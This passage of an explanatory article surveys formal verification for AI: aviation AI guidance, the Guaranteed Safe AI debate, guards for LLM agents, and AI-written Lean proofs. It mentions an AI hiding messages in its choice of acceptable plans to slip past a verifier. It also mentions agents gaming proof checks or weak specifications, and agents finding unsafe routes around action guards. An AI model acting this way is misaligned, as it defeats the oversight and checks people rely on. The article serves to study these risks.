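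Slides from SAE International (2025) date that statement to April 2021. They also announce guidance, known as ED-324 in Europe, on developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, with a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE has listed the document as a draft due at the end of December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. In September 2026, the agency was still preparing its response to public comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, and a second proposal will adapt it to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA extended a separate concept paper to more advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent.

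The US FAA is also developing guidance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes what manufacturers will probably have to establish, including a model's limits and what happens in conditions that differ from its training data. Proofs like those for ACAS Xu could supply part of this evidence by showing that a network behaves acceptably for every input in a stated region. They would not restore traceability or show that the region includes everything the aircraft will encounter.

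EASA has also been examining systems that advise the crew. One company has entered an EASA contest with a program that helps pilots compare options, and the company stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions. If the program relies on a trained network, Rushby's check for mode confusion would be hard to apply, because the network has no short list of modes to compare with the pilot's beliefs.

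### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious plan that does not require a proof about the network. A co-author later summarised and defended it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Under this plan, the AI system only proposes actions. A separate verifier allows an action if it can use a model of the action's possible effects on the world to prove that the action meets a safety specification. Milner's LCF divided the work between tactics and kernel in the same way.

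Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a tank that must not exceed 50 degrees. According to the world model, the temperature can rise by at most 3 degrees a minute. A simple backup controller can stop the rise, but it takes a minute to work, so it must take over when the tank is at 47 degrees or below. The verifier therefore lets the AI system continue for another minute only if the tank is at 44 degrees or below, because it will then be at 47 or below when the minute ends. Otherwise, the backup takes over. This check doesn't require examining the AI system's parameters or predicting what it will do in an hour's time.

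Andrew Dickson objected in an essay that formal proofs about AI systems apply to a simplified model of the world, not the world itself. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had verified that the onboard software was free of certain bugs, but nobody had proved that the spacecraft would land. Dickson added that a useful world model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions.

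The co-author replied that the model can be inexact as long as it allows everything that could really happen, like the abstractions that model checkers use. The tank's model does not predict the temperature, so it needs no information about the weather or the pump's age. A monitor can also compare events with the model and switch to the backup if they do not match.

The monitor removes the need for an exact model, but it protects the tank only within limits. Suppose the temperature can rise by 4 degrees a minute. If the tank starts at 44, it reaches 48 before the monitor detects the discrepancy, and may reach 52 while the backup takes effect. If it starts at 40, it peaks safely at 48. The monitor makes up for a wrong model only if the designers left enough margin, and to do that they have to guess how wrong the model might be.

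Hatfield-Dodds objected that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer experts to spend the time listing what could go wrong and why. The co-author answered that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions, and that this one makes them explicit so others can inspect them. For a cooling tank, listing possible failures and writing down assumptions are nearly the same task, because engineers can measure how fast the tank heats up. The two tasks differ when nobody knows how to measure or even state the assumption.

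Biology is the main test case. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed machines that make DNA only after proving it safe. Hatfield-Dodds said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and Dickson thought it would mean simulating a whole human body. The co-author proposed a cruder check for viruses, which would compare each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the sequence if any pair could let the virus in. Because this model is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

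The cruder check improves on simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. A DNA sequence that makes a bacterium produce a poison would need another check. The co-author also acknowledged that the full scheme is currently too hard. Tegmark and Omohundro also give the more modest example of a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could probably verify software that compares each order with a list, but the list would not contain a newly designed pathogen.

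Part of the disagreement was about what "guaranteed" means. Dickson understood the advocates to be promising failure rates of zero. The co-author said that a guarantee could also be an upper limit on a probability, such as at most a 1 per cent chance that part of a system overheats during operation. Such a limit has to be very small to be reassuring. If a hundred independent systems each have a 1 per cent chance of overheating, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

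An AI system with harmful goals might also hide a message in a plan that passes every check. If 1,024 plans are acceptable, its choice among them can carry ten bits of information. The co-author proposed proving that the accepted answer is the only correct one, so that the AI system can only give it or refuse. This works for some mathematical questions, but most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions. For those, the co-author suggested limiting how much information the choice can carry.

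Dickson also asked how buyers would know that the machine they received is the one the proof describes. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular program, as the co-author proposed, but buyers still have to trust that nobody altered the hardware. Hardware can also differ from its intended design by accident, as the Pentium's division table did.

The critics and the co-author come closest to agreeing on the plan's scope. The co-author wrote that natural language is so open that a formal definition of safety for chatbots seems out of reach. The plan suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. It is meant to contain AI systems too dangerous for people to deal with directly, without giving those systems the right goals. Hatfield-Dodds argued that verified tools would not remove the need for other safety work, because machine learning will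 outperform them at many tasks and people will use it. The co-author largely agrees and recommends the plan as one part of a portfolio.

Whether the plan can work outside well-understood systems depends mostly on who writes the world models. Dickson doubted that AI would help write them before it became dangerous, because the evidence that AI was useful mainly concerned proofs. The co-author expected AI assistants to draft models that people then inspect. ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. The completed examples that the co-author cites as grounds for optimism include seL4 and the HACMS vehicles, but these are successes with conventional software.

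### How good the evidence has to be

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on the engineering of aircraft controls and other critical systems to examine AI. They ask what the system is, how good it has to be, how its importance should affect its development, and how much to trust it. They are concerned that AI developers define the system's boundary too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories to justify confidence in the system's behavior.

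They also warn that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that everyday methods do not scale up to that level. In aviation, for example, regulators usually expect a catastrophic failure to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Running a system for ten years without a failure gives 87,600 hours of experience. Under standard statistical assumptions, this supports 95 per cent confidence only that failures are rarer than about one in 29,000 hours. Confidence in the one-in-a-billion figure has to come from knowledge of how the system works, and proofs supply some of that knowledge for conventional software.

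Bloomfield and Rushby recommend assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link a claim about safety to the evidence for it. Someone writing one for a chatbot would have to state who uses the chatbot, what it can do on their behalf and what harm a wrong answer would cause. A proof about the software can support one part of the argument, but the other parts need their own evidence.

### Proving things about the software around a language model

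Their question about the system's boundary matters most for agents, which are language models with tools that let them send messages, change files or move money. The model is too large to verify, but the software that carries out its requests is ordinary code. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than twenty leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Provable mechanisms to stop specific dangerous actions, such as smuggling out data, ranked ninth in importance. The paper discloses that one co-author helped found a company that could profit from this recommendation, though the experts' answers determined the ranking.

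Suppose an agent at a company's help desk may read a customer's record only after the customer has passed an identity check. In temporal logic, with W meaning "unless", this is:

```
¬read W checked
```

A small program, the guard, stands between the language model and the records:

| Guard's state | Customer passes the check | Model asks to read the record |
|---|---|---|
| Not checked | Becomes "checked" | Guard refuses |
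| Checked | No change | Guard allows it |

The verifier treats the language model as part of the environment and assumes nothing about it, so the model may request anything at any time. The two rows still show that nobody reads a record before the identity check. The proof covers every text the model could produce, and the model's billions of parameters make no difference. The proof assumes that the identity check works and that the agent has no other route to the records.

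Even with this rule, the guard will let the agent read another customer's record after one customer passes the check, because the formula does not require the record to belong to the customer who passed. The proof is correct but does not catch this error, because the error is in the specification.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. It treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, so when the plan ends, a checker can determine whether it met even a liveness requirement, such as "the agent eventually closes the case".

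Specification was the bottleneck. When language models translated English descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. Many of the others may look correct, because a formula can be grammatical and still describe a different rule. If a verifier proves a plan correct against such a formula, people may trust the plan more than they would have without a proof.

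Guards that check each action as it happens are the most mature approach. In one study of household agents, such monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. But these guards check only single actions or short sequences, and an agent can do harm through a longer series of steps that each look acceptable. In another study, of agents that handle transactions, guards blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

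The figures may not hold elsewhere. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest rating for certainty, since each depends on one or two studies in a narrow setting. The result about transactions comes from a single study that nobody has independently repeated, but the problem it illustrates does not depend on the exact percentage. A guard that refuses every request satisfies any rule about what an agent must never do, so the company also needs a specification of the work it wants done. For most office tasks, that is much harder to write than a list of forbidden actions.

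## Having AI write the proofs

A language model is too large to verify, but people can rely on the proofs it writes because a proof kernel checks every step, no matter who wrote it. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced formal proofs millions of lines long, including one about widely used encryption software and another about the best-known open problem in mathematics.

### Propose, check, repair

Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n by keeping a running total, a:

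```
total(0, a)      =  a
total(n + 1, a)  =  total(n, a + n + 1)
```

Starting from total(3, 0), it computes total(2, 3), total(1, 5) and total(0, 6), and returns 6. Someone asks a language model to prove in Lean that total(n, 0) = n(n + 1)/2 for every n. The model proposes induction. The case n = 0 works, but Lean rejects the attempt and reports what is left over, which in tidied form is:

```
known:     total(n, 0)     = n(n + 1)/2
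to prove:  total(n, n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2
```

The known fact covers only a running total of 0, and the goal starts from n + 1. The model reads this message and tries a stronger statement that allows any starting total:

```
total(n, a) = a + n(n + 1)/2
```

This time the induction succeeds, and setting a to 0 gives the original claim. The adder needed the same kind of repair when its induction covered only a carry of 0. Most error messages come from the parts of Lean around the kernel, but the finished proof must still pass the kernel's check.

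*QEDIA* (2026) describes a fuller version of this loop, for programs that run on quantum computers. A leading agent sets the task and hands each proof to a subagent, which first tries existing lemmas and automatic tactics, then edits the proof in response to Lean's messages. A proof that compiles must still pass several checks. Lean lists the axioms behind each theorem, and the leading agent searches the text for commands that bypass the kernel, such as "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a statement without a proof. When the task concerns a program, Lean also checks that the theorem matches a Hoare triple (the P{Q}R of 1969) that was set in advance. But the leading agent, itself a language model, judges whether the statements and definitions express the intended mathematics.

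### Why a bad author is tolerable

Suppose one in a hundred of a model's proofs is correct, and a careful human reviewer misses one in a hundred wrong proofs. Out of every hundred proofs, the reviewer approves the correct one and, on average, 0.99 wrong ones, so about half the approved proofs are wrong. A sound kernel accepts no wrong proofs, so the model's wrong attempts only waste computing time.

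This reasoning does not extend to the specification, because a kernel cannot check that a statement means what people wanted. If a model writes a sorting program and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. If the specification also requires the output to contain the same values as the input, the program can still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, dropping the repeated 3. A person would be unlikely to write either program by accident, but a system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something may well find them, since they are easier to prove correct than a real sort.

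*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports related false successes. AI agents used Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, to write proofs that two cryptographic libraries met human-written contracts. To block known cheats, the researchers added automatic checks that reject any change that weakens a claim, adds to what users must trust or breaks another part of the library. They concede that these checks stop only the cheats someone has thought of.

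An agent could also exploit a bug in the solver that a verification tool relies on. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built formally verified checkers that examine a certificate for each of the solver's answers. For the Rust packages tested, Verus users no longer have to trust the SMT solver Z3. The paper still warns that agents can "just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software", and identifies the protection of the specifications as the greater weakness.

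### Seventeen million lines about the zeta function

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function ζ, which takes a complex number as input and is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. It states that apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every input at which ζ is zero has real part 1/2.

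Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading one line a second without sleep would take 201 days. Yet the next day, the non-profit that develops Lean issued a joint statement with the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics. The statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the theorem was stated correctly and that its proof was correct.

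Members of the two communities had to answer four questions, none of which required reading the argument:

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Is every step valid? | They ran Lean's kernel and several independent checkers |
| Is this the Riemann Hypothesis? | They compared the theorem with Mathlib's existing statement |
| Does the proof assume anything extra? | They listed its axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones |
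| Could the files tamper with a checker? | They checked an exported copy that contained no runnable code |

The first and last questions were pressing because Lean's developers had blocked three ways to prove False two months earlier. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof, though relying on that guarantee still means trusting whatever checked the formal proof.

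The second question had a good answer because people had written the statement first. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on adding it to Mathlib, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof. In words, it is roughly:

```
for every complex number s:
   if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1,
   then the real part of s is 1/2
```

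The statement includes the condition s ≠ 1 because mathematicians leave ζ(1) undefined, while a function in Lean must return something for every input. A reviewer has to understand details like this one and the definition of ζ, but they are very short compared with the proof. Sutherland, who helped check the files, also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If Mathlib's formula had meant something weaker than the hypothesis, such a derivation would probably have failed.

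The kernel's check establishes that the statement follows from the standard axioms, but it doesn't explain why the statement is true. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. At the start of December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided what to do. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by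 mathematicians, which is close to the social process of explanation that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis defended in 1979. In this case the experts announced "full confidence" before they had the explanation, which they still expect to find.

### The code behind Signal

People verifying software can seldom take a trusted statement of what to prove from a library. Metz wrote in The New York Times that mathematics has had settled rules for centuries, but someone who wants to verify an application must first define how it should behave.

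On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind presented a project in which its system, AlphaProof Code, proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. The proofs are about the compiled program, the instructions that an ARM processor runs under Linux, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

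The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. One lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline. The other, called the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the keys during a conversation, so that someone who steals the current key cannot work out earlier ones and eventually loses access to new messages. DeepMind proved that outsiders cannot read the messages, that the correspondents are who they claim to be, and that messages sent before and after a temporary compromise of a device stay protected.

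Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million connect it to the individual machine instructions. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof rests on some 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, which is a good ratio, but it is also three times the length of seL4's entire C code.

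AI agents drafted the Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the operating system's behaviour, and these definitions are part of what people must trust. If an agent described one instruction wrongly and nobody noticed, the proofs would be valid for a slightly different processor. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes DeepMind's account that human experts reviewed every specification, and that agents then flagged 1 per cent of the codebase for people to examine. If "codebase" means the Lean code, that is about 65,000 lines.

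The team also reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a copy of the library. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the version secure, since an agent can fail because it got stuck. The proofs also show that the specification was strict enough to exclude those two bugs, though two known bugs are a small sample.

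DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. But the proofs assume the basic cryptographic functions are secure without checking their code, and cover two-person conversations but not group chats, as Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* points out. They also don't cover the rest of the app, which displays every message after decrypting it.

### Four weeks and twenty person-years

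DeepMind says the verification took four weeks. Press accounts compare this with "twenty years" for seL4, but the four weeks are calendar time and the twenty years are person-years. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly two person-years for building the kernel and twenty for verifying it. Thirty people working full time for four weeks would put in about 2.3 person-years, so the saving in human effort is probably large, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the size of the team.

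The seL4 team also had to develop many of its tools, while DeepMind could build on earlier verification of smaller parts of Signal's code within Signal Shot, a public project that began in April 2026. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google would not disclose what its analysis cost. Comparing lines of proof would be even less useful, since proofs about machine code are long and nothing requires agents to keep them short.

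*SafeJIT* (2026) gives a clearer record of a smaller project on a just-in-time compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code while they run. One researcher guided agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 for four weeks, and the agents made 1,395 of the project's 1,411 recorded changes. A coordinator agent wrote specifications, gave groups of functions to about six worker agents at a time, and merged their results. A month of one person's time is very little for a proof that reaches the machine code. However, the proof was meant to show only memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and this is much weaker than the functional correctness proved for seL4. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents moved the verified compiler CompCert from Coq to Lean in six weeks, though they had a finished proof to follow.

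### How often the proofs succeed

Successful projects don't show how often agents fail. *ProofCoder* (2026) tested several systems on 200 lemmas taken from SV-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify software. Some lemmas concern assertions in the code, some concern overflow, and most concern loop invariants. Earlier systems proved between 12 and 35.5 per cent of the lemmas. The table compares AutoRocq, an agent for the prover Rocq, with one configuration of ProofCoder:

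| System and language model | All 200 | Assertions (49) | Overflow (30) | Loop invariants (121) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRocq, GPT-4.1 | 70 | 21 | 11 | 38 |
| AutoRocq, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 | 30 | 22 | 34 |
| ProofCoder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 111 | 31 | 22 | 58 |

With the newer model, AutoRocq did better on assertions and overflow but proved slightly fewer loop invariants. Switching from AutoRocq to ProofCoder with the same model produced 25 more proofs, 24 of them about loop invariants, so part of the recent progress comes from how people organise the agent's loop. ProofCoder cost 52 cents per lemma on average, against 68 cents for AutoRocq, and took about two minutes longer.

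Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more than a year old by late 2026, so these results probably understate what the newest models can do. They also don't measure whether a model can come up with the lemmas itself, because every lemma is given.

### Deciding what to prove

DeepMind's researchers, who had spent most of their effort on specifications, wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and the company Theorem, bases its specifications on fuzz harnesses that developers have already written. These are short programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem that the compiled program does not crash on any input below 64 megabytes, and Claude proves the theorem in Rocq. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and starts again. The designers penalise repairs to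 discourage Claude from removing the feature that crashes. Lim and colleagues report that the project covered 239 harnesses from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed series of calls. In their example, a library opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. A mistake in the read function limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of what remains. If the stream has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs from byte 40 to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once before closing the stream, so a proof that the harness never crashes is correct even though the library still has the bug.

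The harness acts as an environment assumption here, because it describes how the outside world uses the library, and it describes too little. A harness that made calls in random order would allow too much. It would read from streams it had never opened, and the resulting crashes would be the caller's fault. Lim and colleagues therefore propose a harness that can make any series of legal calls, with the rules on order in temporal logic. For the stream they could be:

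```
¬read W open
G (close → (¬read W open))
```

A program may read from a stream only while it is open. It may read twice, so trying to prove this harness safe exposes the bug. Agents extracted the rules from each library's code and documentation, another language model judged them, and Lim and colleagues checked the results by hand. They have published harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for other researchers, because proving something about any number of calls in any order is much harder. Their stream library is an illustration, so it shows that a correct proof can miss a bug in this way, but not how often this happens in practice.

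Rules extracted from code may reproduce the code's mistakes, a risk chip engineers already face when language models draft assertions from a circuit. Starting from an English description avoids this, but the model can misread the English. *FCP* (2026) had models turn English requirements into formal ones, then checked AI-written programs against them, first on a limited range of inputs and then by proof. Of 1,535 checks that passed on the limited range, the proofs confirmed 1,517 for every input and 11 up to a bound, while 7 failed. One of the failures exposed a planted bug that the limited check had missed and that took six calls to appear. But in a task about gift cards, the models that wrote the formal requirements misread the English in the same way, and the AI-written programs passed every proof against those mistaken requirements.

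The gift card case casts doubt on a remedy suggested in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which reports on using agents to write verified security software. Now that agents are cheap, several could independently derive a program and its tests from the same published standard, and any disagreement would reveal an error. But the agents may all make the same mistake, although people can at least measure how often this happens. In the paper's own project, human reviewers and outside material caught errors that the proofs had missed. The outside material, which did not depend on how an agent read the standard, included published inputs with known correct outputs and trials with other software that implements the same standard.

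No one appears to have measured in general how often AI-written software specifications are wrong or trivially true. The nearest figures, from the planning benchmark that Dantas and colleagues describe, show low accuracy, but planning problems differ from software and models have improved since. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired that his team does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs without control. Some projects have already come close to this. In SafeJIT, the coordinating agent wrote specifications and also managed the agents that proved them.
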